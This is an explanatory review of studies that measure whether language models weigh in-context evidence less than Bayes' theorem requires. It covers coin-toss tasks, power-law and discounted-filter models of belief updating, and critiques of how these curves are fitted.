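# Sub-Bayesian discounting of evidence in language models: how it is measured and what may cause it

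## How an ideal Bayesian learner weighs accumulating evidence

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what comes next. When a prompt contains evidence on some question, the model's predictions shift. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief, determines how large the shift should be. Sub-Bayesian discounting means giving accumulated evidence less weight than the theorem requires.

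Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave language models a written record of 64 coin tosses and asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred. The right answer is about 48 higher for a record with 75% heads than for one with 25%. In three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the fitted slopes imply rises of only roughly 1, 10 and 16. However, the result depends on how the researchers elicit the prediction. One of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B, followed the record much more closely when they measured the probability it gave to heads as the next outcome, with a slope of 0.74 against an ideal of 0.97.

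An ideal Bayesian learner, also called an ideal observer, is a hypothetical learner that applies Bayes' theorem exactly. It needs a stated starting belief and a model of how the evidence arises, because the right answer depends on both.

### Two coin tasks

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% of the time (hypothesis A) or 40% of the time (hypothesis B). The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before any toss, here one half. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed tosses if a given hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis after the tosses. With only two hypotheses it is easier to work with the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, the *log-odds*:

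$$\log\frac{P(A\mid \text{tosses})}{P(B\mid \text{tosses})} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \log\frac{P(\text{tosses}\mid A)}{P(\text{tosses}\mid B)}$$

The ratio inside the last term is the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under A than under B. For a single head it is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so a head adds log 1.5 = 0.405 (natural logarithm) to the log-odds and a tail subtracts 0.405. If the tosses are independent given the coin's bias, Bayes factors multiply and their logarithms add, so the hundredth head adds exactly as much to the log-odds as the first. Only the surplus of heads over tails matters, so ten heads in ten tosses and sixty heads in 110 tosses both give log-odds of 4.05, a probability of about 0.98 for A.

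The same learner appears to slow down on the probability scale. The first head raises its probability of A from 0.50 to 0.60, while an eleventh surplus head raises it only from 0.983 to 0.989. Both heads add 0.405 to the log-odds, so the learner is not discounting the later one.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) traces its tests to a psychology experiment, the bookbag-and-poker-chip task of Phillips and Edwards (1966), in which people watched chips drawn from one of two bags and judged which bag it was. People revised their judgments too little, which Phillips and Edwards called conservatism. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) gives ChatGPT a version with two bingo cages instead of bags. Cage A holds four balls marked N and two marked G, cage B holds three of each, and a ten-sided die picks cage A with probability 0.3. Six draws give three of each letter. Each N multiplies the odds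 of A by 4/3 and each G multiplies them by 2/3, so an even split is evidence for B. The Bayes factor is 0.70 and the prior odds are 3/7, so the probability of A falls from 0.30 to 0.23. A model that stayed at 0.30 because the draws "cancel out" would be ignoring evidence.

The other coin task drops the two fixed hypotheses. The bias may be anything from 0 to 1, and the prior is uniform: every value is equally plausible at the start. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the ideal observer gives the next toss a probability of heads equal to

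$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The uniform prior acts like two imaginary tosses, one head and one tail, added to the real ones. Its *prior strength*, the number of observations the starting belief is worth, is two.

Li and colleagues point out that one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a prediction of 0.5. One further head moves the prediction from the short record to 3/5 = 0.60, a change of 0.10, and the prediction from the long record to 22/43, a change of 0.012. In general, a head moves a prediction of *p* by (1 − *p*)/(*n* + 3). So a model whose predictions change less with each toss as the record grows may be updating correctly. It discounts new tosses only if the changes shrink faster than this formula allows. This is consistent with the first task, because within the second task each head still adds a fixed amount to the log-odds between any two particular biases (0.405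 for biases of 0.6 and 0.4). The prediction changes less because each new toss is weighed against more earlier evidence.

Samanta and colleagues gave seven open models, of 3 to 70 billion parameters, up to 100 coin tosses and compared their predictions with the same formula. The models erred in both directions. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often went past the ideal observer, towards 0 or 1. Part of the overshoot may come from the prompt, "Predict the next flip", which can reasonably be read as a request to name the likelier side.

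### How a language model returns a prediction

None of these experiments retrains the model. In *in-context learning*, a model adapts its predictions to material in the prompt without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. The prompt may contain coin tosses, worked examples of a task or a long conversation, and the model conditions on all of it.

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers can read a belief directly from these probabilities. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and took the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". When a model split "tails" into two tokens, they multiplied the probability of the first by that of the second given the first. They then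 rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to sum to 1. If a model gave 0.30 to heads, 0.20 to tails and the rest to other continuations, its rescaled probability of heads would be 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Other experiments ask the model to state an estimate, and some let it reason in writing first.

Most current language models use *attention* to connect a prediction to the earlier text. At each position, the network takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, with weights that depend on the tokens' content and sum to one. A longer record leaves a smaller average share for each toss, so attention is an obvious possible cause when evidence seems to lose weight, but it does not rule out exact updating. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small attention-based networks, known as transformers, on puzzles with a computable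 posterior. In one puzzle, the network had to infer a secret one-to-one matching of twenty symbols as pairs were revealed. The transformers' uncertainty matched that of the exact posterior to between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a bit. Multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network, missed by orders of magnitude at matched capacity, though some recurrent networks without attention also did well on some of the puzzles. The transformers were trained only on the puzzle in question, so the experiment shows what the architecture can do, and a model trained on general text may behave differently.

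### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

Theory gives a reason to expect language models to behave like Bayesian learners. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose each stretch of training text depends on a hidden variable, such as the bias of a coin. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the predictor with the lowest average penalty is then the Bayesian one, which averages the predictions for each value of the hidden variable, weighted by that value's posterior probability. The result holds for unlimited data and a network of unlimited capacity.

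The prior in that proof is the frequency of each hidden value in the training data, which need not be uniform. In ordinary text, most coins are fair. Suppose an ideal learner's prior carries as much weight as 100 tosses, half of them heads. After seeing 48 heads in 64 tosses, it would predict heads with probability 0.60, while a learner with a uniform prior would predict 0.74. The first learner would seem to discount the evidence heavily if it were compared with the second, even though its prediction is correct given its own prior.

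*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used the same idea to explain how language models use prompts. Its running example is a prompt that lists names with nationalities, Albert Einstein with German and Mahatma Gandhi with Indian, and ends on Marie Curie. The language model GPT-3 puts most probability on "Polish". In this account, every training document has a hidden *concept*, such as the style of an encyclopedia biography, which governs how the text moves from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such documents well, a model must infer the concept from the opening sentences. It makes the same inference when the examples in a prompt share a concept.

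Formally, the concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that steps between unseen states and emits a token at each. After *n* examples, the evidence multiplies the weight of a rival concept θ, relative to the concept behind the prompt, by

$$\exp\big(n \cdot r_n(\theta)\big)$$

where *r<sub>n</sub>* is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If that average settles at a negative number, the rival's weight falls exponentially. This is the two-hypothesis coin task again: the exponent is a log Bayes factor that grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples.

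The proof assumes that the model reproduces the distribution of its training text exactly, that the prompt's concept belongs to the family that generated that text, and that the separator between examples does not strongly favour any one concept. It also assumes that each example provides more information about the concept than is lost at the joins between examples. The joins lose information because they create sequences that are odd in ordinary prose, such as "German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Under these assumptions, the model's most probable answer becomes the right one as the number of examples goes to infinity.

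The theorem barely constrains the size of an update, because it concerns only which answer ranks first as the number of examples goes to infinity. A learner that counted every example at half its value would also satisfy it, since exp(*n* · *r<sub>n</sub>*/2) also goes to zero. The theorem is therefore compatible with severe discounting in every finite prompt.

Exact fit is also a demanding assumption. On artificial text Xie and colleagues generated from five concepts, a 16-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older, recurrent kind of network) predicted held-out text almost equally well, with losses of 1.33 and 1.35. Yet the transformer answered 85% of in-context questions correctly and the LSTM 96%. In-context learning failed on concepts outside the original five. Reordering the same four examples changed a smaller transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%, whereas an observer that treats the examples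 as independent would give the same answer for every order.

The evidence in ordinary prompts is also hard to count. A Stanford AI Lab post on this work describes an experiment by Min and colleagues in which twelve models saw examples with randomly chosen answers, and performance barely dropped. This makes sense if in-context learning consists in locating a familiar concept, because the inputs, the range of possible answers and the layout are then evidence too. In that case, twenty labelled examples are not twenty units of evidence about the labels, and an experimenter who counts them that way has the wrong ideal observer. The same post mentions a contrary case, in which GPT-3 learned an arbitrary mapping from sports to animals and from vegetables to sports. The answers in the examples plainly mattered there, and it is hard to imagine a ready-made concept that would fit.

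Later tests count against the strong claim that a general-purpose language model is a Bayesian learner. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites findings that such models change their predictions when independent evidence is reordered, and that they weight evidence by its position. In the paper's own experiments, models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered directly. Modern reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps first, computed the posterior exactly when the task supplied the prior and the likelihoods. Knowing Bayes' rule therefore seems to be a different ability from updating by it in a single step.

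### Three kinds of shortfall

A learner can give evidence less weight than Bayes' theorem requires in different ways. It might, for example, discount every piece of evidence by the same fraction. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) fitted a line to observed changes in log-odds against the changes the theorem requires, and found a slope below 1 for every model. A constant discount would produce such a slope, but so could an average over other patterns.

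Alternatively, a learner may give early evidence full weight and later evidence less and less. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports this pattern for Llama 3.1 70B in repeated games, where the slope began near 1 and fell below 1 in later rounds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes the slowing accumulation of evidence with a power law in the number of examples.

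Alternatively, a learner may give evidence full weight when it arrives and less weight later. Gupta and colleagues fitted their coin data with a factor that shrinks the old counts at every toss, and *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) presents a related view.

Invented learners show how these come apart in the two-hypothesis task. The entries are log-odds in favour of the heads-biased coin, starting from zero.

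| Learner | 10 heads | 20 heads | 10 heads, then 10 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 4.05 | 8.11 | 0 |
| Every toss at half weight | 2.03 | 4.05 | 0 |
| Later tosses add less (*N* heads count as √*N*) | 1.28 | 1.81 | +0.75 |
| Old evidence keeps 90% of its weight per toss | 2.64 | 3.56 | −1.72 |

After ten heads, all three flawed learners favour heads too weakly, so that measurement alone cannot distinguish them. They differ once ten tails have followed. The learner that under-weights every flip equally returns to zero, the one with dwindling increments still leans towards heads, and the forgetful one leans towards tails.

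Forgetting also makes a learner over-react to the latest toss in the task with an unknown bias. If old counts keep 90% of their weight with each toss, a long balanced record eventually counts as about ten tosses, and one new head moves the prediction by 0.05 instead of 0.012. A test that measures only the response to the latest toss would therefore show the opposite of discounting, even though the learner under-weights the record as a whole.

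The +0.75 in the table depends on the assumption that each toss keeps the weight it had when it arrived. A learner could instead shrink the total evidence as the record grows, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. A balanced record would then bring the total back to zero. Their main experiments cannot distinguish between the two versions because every example in those prompts pointed the same way.

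## Evidence that grows more slowly than the number of examples

When there are two fixed hypotheses and every example in a prompt favours the same one, the ideal observer's log-odds rise in a straight line. Bigelow and colleagues propose that a language model's log-odds follow a flattening curve instead:

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid N\text{ examples})}{P(\text{not }c\mid N\text{ examples})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

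Here *c* is a concept, such as a personality that the model may adopt in its answers, and *N* is the number of examples that fit it. The constant *b* is the log-odds before the first example, and γ sets the scale of the evidence. The log-odds grow linearly with *N* when the discount exponent α is zero, but each example adds less than the one before it when α is between zero and one. The full formula also has a term for *steering*, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations. Steering shifts the log-odds by an amount proportional to the vector's strength, whatever the number of examples.

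### From a falling loss to a discount

Bigelow and colleagues start their derivation with an ideal learner, for which they assume that a concept's log-likelihood drops by a fixed amount with each answer in the prompt that contradicts it. They take this assumption from a 2008 model of how people learn rules. Every answer in their prompts fits the concept, so after *N* answers only the complement's log-likelihood has dropped, by *N* times the fixed amount, and the log Bayes factor grows in proportion to *N*.

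The next assumption concerns the language model. Its *loss* on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the loss on the *n*-th example, *L*(*n*), falls towards a floor as a power law:

$$L(n) - L(\infty) = \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}$$

They add up this excess loss over all *N* examples and replace the sum with an integral:

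$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

They then divide by *N*, the growth they expect of an ideal learner, to get a discount factor of γ*N*<sup>−α</sup>, where γ = *A*/(1 − α). Multiplying the ideal learner's *N* units of evidence by this factor gives γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup>, the evidence term in the formula.

With α = 0.5, 100 examples count as √100 = 10. The hundredth example adds √100 − √99 = 0.05, a twentieth of what the first one added. (In the original sum the hundredth term is a tenth of the first. The ratio changes because the integral overstates the first example's share.) Other values of α give very different amounts of discounting:

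| α | 10 examples count as | 100 examples count as | Hundredth example, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 31.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.008 |

The exponent also determines how many examples it takes to shift a model's behaviour. Suppose a model starts at log-odds of −3, a probability of about 5%, and reaches even odds after ten examples. Without discounting, it would reach +3, about 95%, after twenty. With α = 0.5 it would take forty, because the evidence term has to double, which requires four times as many examples.

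A constant discount would change the fitted γ but not α, because it only lowers the slope of the straight line. α measures how much less later examples count than the model's first example. Checking whether the first example got its proper weight requires an independent figure for how much one example should count.

The division by *N* is the weakest step. The numerator is the model's own accumulated loss, while the denominator is the accumulated evidence against the wrong concept. These differ even for an ideal learner. Suppose its prior for the concept is 5%, that the concept always produces the matching answer, and that its complement produces that answer half the time. Each example then adds log 2 = 0.69 to the log-odds, without limit. But the learner's total loss can never exceed log 20 = 3.0, however long the prompt, because it gives the whole sequence of answers a probability of at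 least 0.05. Its loss per example eventually falls exponentially while its evidence keeps growing linearly. The derivation therefore suggests a shape for the curve, which has to be justified by how well it fits, but does not establish that a power law in the loss implies a discount on the evidence.

### Where the formula came from

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used the same expression earlier, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, but their *N* counts training steps and their learner is the training process.

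They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. In one of them, a network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next ball. The training data come from a limited set of urns, so a network can do well in two ways. It can memorise those urns and work out which of them it is looking at, or it can estimate the contents of any urn from the balls drawn so far. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a gradual accumulation of evidence between these two strategies. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

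$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \text{complexity penalty}$$

where Δ*L* is the average amount by which memorising lowers the loss. The penalty reflects an assumed preference of neural networks for simpler solutions, and it grows with the number of urns to memorise.

The discount makes sense in this setting because training adjusts a network's weights in small steps and learns less from each sample than an ideal learner would. Many studies have found that loss falls as a power law in the amount of training data. Wurgaft and colleagues account for this inefficiency by defining an effective number of samples, which comes out as γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup>. Their formula, with three free parameters fitted across eleven training runs, closely predicted the networks' outputs. In the urn task, the average rank correlation was 0.97 over many variations of network size, sequence length and number of ball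 types.

None of this applies directly to a prompt, because in-context learning changes no weights. Bigelow and colleagues rely instead on reports of power laws within the context. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an "in-context neural scaling law" for models that predict how a system changes over time. Research on long prompts that bypass safety training also reports such power laws. These findings support the assumption about the loss, but they don't establish whether the falling loss reflects discounted evidence.

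### Personas and flipped labels

Bigelow and colleagues' main experiments ask a model Yes-or-No questions about whether it would say a given statement. The questions cover five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 questions, and the answer that fits it is Yes for half of them and No for the other half, so a model cannot succeed by repeating one word. The prompt contains up to 128 questions already answered in character, followed by a new question, and the researchers measure the probabilities the model assigns to Yes and No.

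The experiment used 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, with 100 random sequences for each combination of length and steering strength. The fit includes 29 steering strengths, so averaging over the sequences gives 725 data points for each persona and model. The formula fitted to them has four free parameters.

The formula's predicted probabilities closely match the observed ones. On held-out data, the correlation between them averaged 0.98 across the five personas for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also predicts how many examples it takes for the persona to become the more likely option. Those predictions correlated with the observed numbers at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma, and at 0.91 for Qwen.

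Llama-3.1-70B needed only a few examples to match a persona, and the correlation was again 0.98. For openness, which models display without any examples, it fell to 0.87. Bigelow and colleagues also tested a task without personas, in which models label the sentiment of sentences from financial texts after seeing examples with systematically swapped labels. Models needed many more examples to adopt the swapped labels than to adopt a persona, but the formula's correlation was still 0.96.

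These correlations are weaker evidence for the exponent than they look. In each round, the researchers held out about three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the results at the missing strengths. The fitting data always included all 25 prompt lengths. The test therefore shows that the formula can fill in a missing steering strength, but it doesn't show that a curve fitted to short prompts predicts results for long ones, where the flattening matters most.

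Bigelow and colleagues plot their curves against *N*<sup>1−α</sup> but give no fitted value of α in the text for any model or task, so readers cannot tell from it whether 100 examples count as 80 or as 8. The correlation can be high for a wide range of exponents, so it does not settle the question. If a model goes from 5% to 95% within a handful of examples and then stays near that level, most of the data points carry almost no information about α. The researchers partly corrected for this by giving less weight to the crowded part of the curve. They also note that the formula fits averages better than individual responses, and averaging different curves can itself produce a power law.

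### Random walks on a hidden graph

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to a different sort of evidence. They place sixteen unrelated nouns on a hidden graph, either a four-by-four grid with 24 links or a ring with 16. A random walk along the links produces a long list of words, and Llama-3.1-8B has to predict the next one. The measure of accuracy is the probability that its prediction is a neighbour of the current word. They model it as

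$$p_0 + (q-p_0)\,\sigma\!\left(b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\right)$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy before the model picks up the graph, *q* is the accuracy afterwards, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. *N* is now the length of the context in tokens.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues are mainly interested in *b*. They let the starting log-odds depend on the number of bits needed to list the graph's links, which is 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. The fitted starting log-odds were lower for the grid, as expected if the model initially treated complicated structures as less likely. When the researchers mixed stretches of both walks in one prompt, the switch to the grid came later as the share of ring walks rose. However, in the condition where both graphs used the same words, the fitted baseline of the starting log-odds reached the search limit of −15, which they warn may have distorted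 the estimated gap between the graphs.

The study provides less evidence about discounting. The text again gives no fitted values of α. The search allowed only values from 0 to 0.99, so the fit could not have shown evidence growing faster than the number of tokens. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also interpret α differently, attributing it to correlations between the steps of a walk. If the steps contain overlapping information, an ideal observer would also give the later ones less weight. The exponent would then describe a property of the evidence rather than a failure of the model.

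### A constant multiplier fits about as well

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) took the opposite starting point in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They assumed that models do accumulate evidence in a straight line and asked how well the resulting curve fits. In the simplest version there are two possibilities, the task that the examples come from and everything else. Their prior probabilities are ρ<sup>+</sup> and ρ<sup>−</sup>, and they give each example a probability of *P*<sup>+</sup> and *P*<sup>−</sup>. After *n* examples, the expected probability of the next one is a weighted average of the two:

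$$w_n P^+ + (1-w_n)\,P^-$$

The weight *w<sub>n</sub>* is the probability that the examples come from the task, and its log-odds are

$$\log\frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \log\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + Kn\,\log\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

This is Bayes' theorem with one addition, the constant *K* that multiplies *n*.

If *P*<sup>+</sup> is 0.9 and *P*<sup>−</sup> is 0.3, each example adds log 3 = 1.10 when *K* is 1 and half as much when *K* is 0.5. For any fixed *K*, the hundredth example adds as much as the first.

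Arora and colleagues introduced *K* because "one example" is not a natural unit of evidence. An example can be several tokens long, and some examples are more informative than others. In their experiments on artificial text, *K* generally rose with the length of the examples. A *K* below 1 can be read as a constant discount only if we already know how much information an example contains.

Arora and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial text like that of Xie and colleagues, again with five hidden sources. Each prompt is a series of short sequences from one source, and the laws are used to predict the probability that the network assigns to the correct last token of each sequence. They compared their law with a power law, a "bounded" power law that also levels off for very short prompts, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of *n*. They measured error as the root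 mean squared error divided by the average observed probability, so an error of 0.03 means that predictions typically miss by 3% of that average.

| Law | Fit to all points, artificial text | Prediction from the first 5% of points | Fit, seven real language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
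| Bayesian, with constant *K* | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |

The laws fit almost equally well when all the points were available. The Bayesian law extrapolated better when the researchers fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the other 95%. Its fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform, which is correct because the five sources were equally common in the training text.

However, the Bayesian law's lead in extrapolation depends on which of its parameters are set equal. The unrestricted law has many parameters that no one can observe directly, such as the probability that one source assigns to another's text, and Arora and colleagues set some of them equal to each other to prevent overfitting. Setting them equal in a different way gave an extrapolation error of 0.0603, almost the same as the power law's. With no restrictions, the law fitted the full curves slightly better,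 with an error of 0.0269, but had the worst extrapolation error, 0.1820. The result is good evidence that a straight-line account can predict well, but weaker evidence that the power law is wrong.

The real models ranged from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and their tasks included three personality questionnaires from the collection that Bigelow and colleagues later used. Arora and colleagues filled each model's context window with examples but discarded the last tenth, because many models performed worse near the end of the window. Errors were much larger than on artificial text, and most differences between laws were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behavior is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but they don't claim to have proved it, since laws with no Bayesian basis fitted equally well.

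Their power law describes the loss on each example, so the comparison bears on Bigelow and colleagues' assumption about the loss but does not directly test the formula for the log-odds. A direct test would be easy to set up by fitting the formula to short prompts twice, once with α fixed at zero and once with α free, and checking which version better predicts the results for long prompts. With α at zero, evidence grows linearly with the number of examples, as it does in the Bayesian law.

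### An ideal learner with a power law

Even a clear win for the power law would not show that a model discounts evidence. Take the coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior, and suppose that every toss lands heads. After *n* − 1 heads, the ideal observer gives another head a probability of *n*/(*n* + 1). Its loss on the *n*-th toss is

$$-\log\frac{n}{n+1} = \log\!\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right) \approx \frac{1}{n}$$

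which is very nearly a power law with an exponent of one. Over *N* tosses the losses add up to exactly log(*N* + 1). The log-odds of heads over tails on the next toss are also log(*N* + 1), because the two probabilities are (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) and 1/(*N* + 2). The log-odds rise quickly at first and then flatten: 0.69 after one head, 2.40 after ten and 4.62 after a hundred.

This learner applies Bayes' theorem exactly and discounts no evidence. Yet applying Bigelow and colleagues' derivation to its losses would give a discount factor of log(129)/128, or about 0.04, after 128 heads. The same pattern can occur without an unbroken run of heads. For a coin with a bias between 0 and 1, the ideal observer's average excess loss also falls as a power law, at roughly 1/(2*n*).

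Fitting the log-odds formula would not reveal the mistake. With *b* = 0, γ = 1.17 and α = 0.7, the formula's probability is 0.10 too high after the first head, but it stays within about 0.01 of the ideal observer's from the fifth head to the 128th. A researcher who interpreted the exponent α literally would conclude that 128 tosses had counted as about four.

The flattening depends on which log-odds one measures. The log-odds between two fixed biases rise steadily, but those of the next outcome level off because the learner still has to allow for biases slightly below 1. Bigelow and colleagues treat the probability of the in-character answer as the probability of the persona, which is correct if a character either always gives the persona's answer or never does. But narcissism comes in degrees, and a fairly narcissistic person might agree with 80% of the statements in a questionnaire. If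 a model is uncertain how strongly the character holds the trait, its task is similar to predicting a coin of unknown bias, and the log-odds of its answers should level off even if it gives every example full weight. Wurgaft and colleagues' urn task has the same structure. Their ideal predictor for an unfamiliar urn adds a few imaginary draws to the observed counts, as the uniform prior does for the coin.

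A uniform prior starts at 50%, whereas most of the personas start out improbable. That is easy to accommodate. Suppose the prior is worth 21 observations, one in character and 20 out of character. The ideal observer then gives the in-character answer a probability of

$$\frac{N+1}{N+21}$$

which is 5% with no examples, 50% after 19 and 87% after 128. Plotted against the logarithm of *N*, this is an S-shaped curve, much like the curves that the belief-dynamics formula produces.

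The two accounts do differ in how steep the rise can be. After 40 examples, this ideal observer has reached only 67%. A model with the same starting point and the same crossing point would reach 79% by then under the formula with α = 0.5, and 96% with no discounting. A sharp rise would therefore rule out this prior, but not ideal learners in general, since a prior that assigns some probability to a character who always answers in persona would allow a much steeper curve.

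## Older evidence that loses weight

Bigelow and colleagues' formula discounts evidence according to how much of it there is. A forgetful learner discounts it according to its age instead.

The *discounted Bayesian filter* describes such a learner. Before each update, the learner raises its old posterior to a power φ, the forgetting factor, and then multiplies by the likelihood of the new observation as usual:

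$$P_t(\theta) \propto P(x_t\mid\theta)\,\big[P_{t-1}(\theta)\big]^{\varphi}$$

With φ = 1 this is Bayes' theorem. A lower φ flattens the old posterior before the new evidence arrives. When there are two hypotheses, it multiplies the old log-odds by φ, so an observation that is *k* steps old keeps φ<sup>*k*</sup> of its original weight. After *N* observations, the weights add up to

$$1+\varphi+\varphi^2+\dots+\varphi^{N-1}=\frac{1-\varphi^N}{1-\varphi}$$

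This sum is the effective number of observations, and it never exceeds 1/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.95, the limit is 20, and ten observations count as 8.0, fifty as 18.5 and a hundred as 19.9.

Such a learner never becomes sure of anything that takes a long record to establish. Suppose the coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time actually lands heads 60% of the time. After 100 tosses, the ideal observer's log-odds average 8.1, which is near certainty, and they keep growing. With φ = 0.95, the learner's log-odds settle at an average of 1.6, a probability of about 84%. They keep fluctuating with the latest tosses, so the learner favours the 40% hypothesis roughly a tenth of the time, even after thousands of tosses.

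Discounting by count has no such ceiling. Under both a power law with α = 0.38 and a filter with φ = 0.95, 128 examples have the weight of about 20. With 1,280 examples, that weight rises to 84 under the power law but stays at 20 under the filter. The filter's result also depends on the order of the evidence, while discounting the total by count ignores order. After fifty heads and fifty tails, the filter's log-odds are −6.9 if the tails come last and +6.9 if the heads come last.

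### Experiments with a sudden change

Gupta and colleagues estimated φ by giving models 100 coin tosses, with a 75% chance of heads for the first fifty and 25% for the rest. They then chose the value of φ that best reproduced each model's predictions throughout the sequence. Three of the models had both a base version and one with *instruction tuning*, further training to follow requests. The table also gives the memory limit that each value of φ implies.

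| Model | φ, base | Limit in tosses | φ, instruction-tuned | Limit in tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Most of these limits are very low, although Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight. At φ = 0.31, the latest toss carries 69% of the total weight, so the model is close to repeating whatever came last.

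*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, by Zhang, Yang and Wang, extends the design to two other tasks. In one, a six-sided die favours one face for fifty rolls and a different face for the next fifty. In the other, the model sees numbers drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean drops from 2 to −2 after the fiftieth number. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions of the same three models and read the model's probabilities for the possible next outcomes at each step. They do not explain how they did this for the normal distribution, where the next number could be any real number.

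They chose φ to minimise the total *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between the model's predictions, *p*, and the filter's, *q*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is the average extra loss from predicting with *q* when outcomes follow *p*. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Every fitted φ was below one, and the instruction-tuned models had lower values than the base models. Zhang and colleagues plot the values but don't list them in the text. Instruction tuning may not always lower φ, since Mistral-7B's φ rose from 0.69 to 0.91 after tuning in Gupta and colleagues' coin task.

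*Forgetting as a Feature* (Tran, Steenhuis and colleagues, 2026) defines the same filter and fitting procedure, but it is not a replication. It reports no fitted φ, and its experiments use question answering, mathematics and programming to test a different method, in which a model reconsiders its reasoning when its confidence drops.

### What the fits leave open

Zhang and colleagues capped φ at one. For a model with perfect memory, estimation errors could therefore only lower the estimate, and the average over several such models would be below one even though none of them forgot anything. The cap probably does not explain the whole result. If all the models had perfect memory and the errors were symmetric, about half the estimates would be exactly one, but all twelve (six models on two tasks) were lower.

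Cautious predictions could lower φ more systematically. Take a coin of unknown bias and a uniform prior. A uniform distribution raised to a power is still uniform, so the filter keeps the prior's two imaginary tosses at full weight and shrinks only the real ones. After a long run of heads, its prediction levels off at 0.95 if φ is 0.95, but at 0.75 if φ is 0.5. A model that remembered every toss but gave muted probabilities could therefore fit best with a low φ. (Gupta and colleagues' filter shrinks the imaginary tosses too, which removes this particular ceiling.)

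Zhang and colleagues also argue that the models are "proficient discounted updaters" because they follow the filter closely. They split the total error into the model's divergence from its best-fitting filter and that filter's divergence from the truth. The first part was typically less than 13% of the total.

The 13% sounds small mainly because the total is so large. In the task with normally distributed numbers, the divergence between the old distribution and the new one is 8. Any learner that has settled on the old mean starts with a divergence of about 8 after the change, and a filter with φ = 0.95 takes dozens of numbers to recover. Averaged over all 100 observations, the error during this recovery alone contributes about 0.8 per observation. A language model could add another 0.12 per observation and stay within the 13%. A model whose predicted mean is wrong by 0.5 at every step has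 about that much divergence, while the average of twenty numbers is typically wrong by 0.22. A comparison with other learners, including one with perfect memory and one that detects the change, would be more informative.

The main difficulty is that the coin's bias changes, so forgetting old tosses improves predictions. At the end of Gupta and colleagues' sequence, the coin has a 25% chance of heads. A learner that weighs all 100 tosses equally predicts about 50%, while a filter with φ = 0.95 predicts about 29%. A learner could do better still by keeping every toss until it noticed the change and then dropping the old ones. Its fitted φ would also be below one, even though its memory does not fade steadily.

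Zhang and colleagues' data give some reason to consider this possibility. When they sorted one model's internal activations into two clusters, the clusters matched the periods before and after the change almost perfectly. The model may register the change, but the clusters could also merely reflect the different outcomes in the two halves of the prompt.

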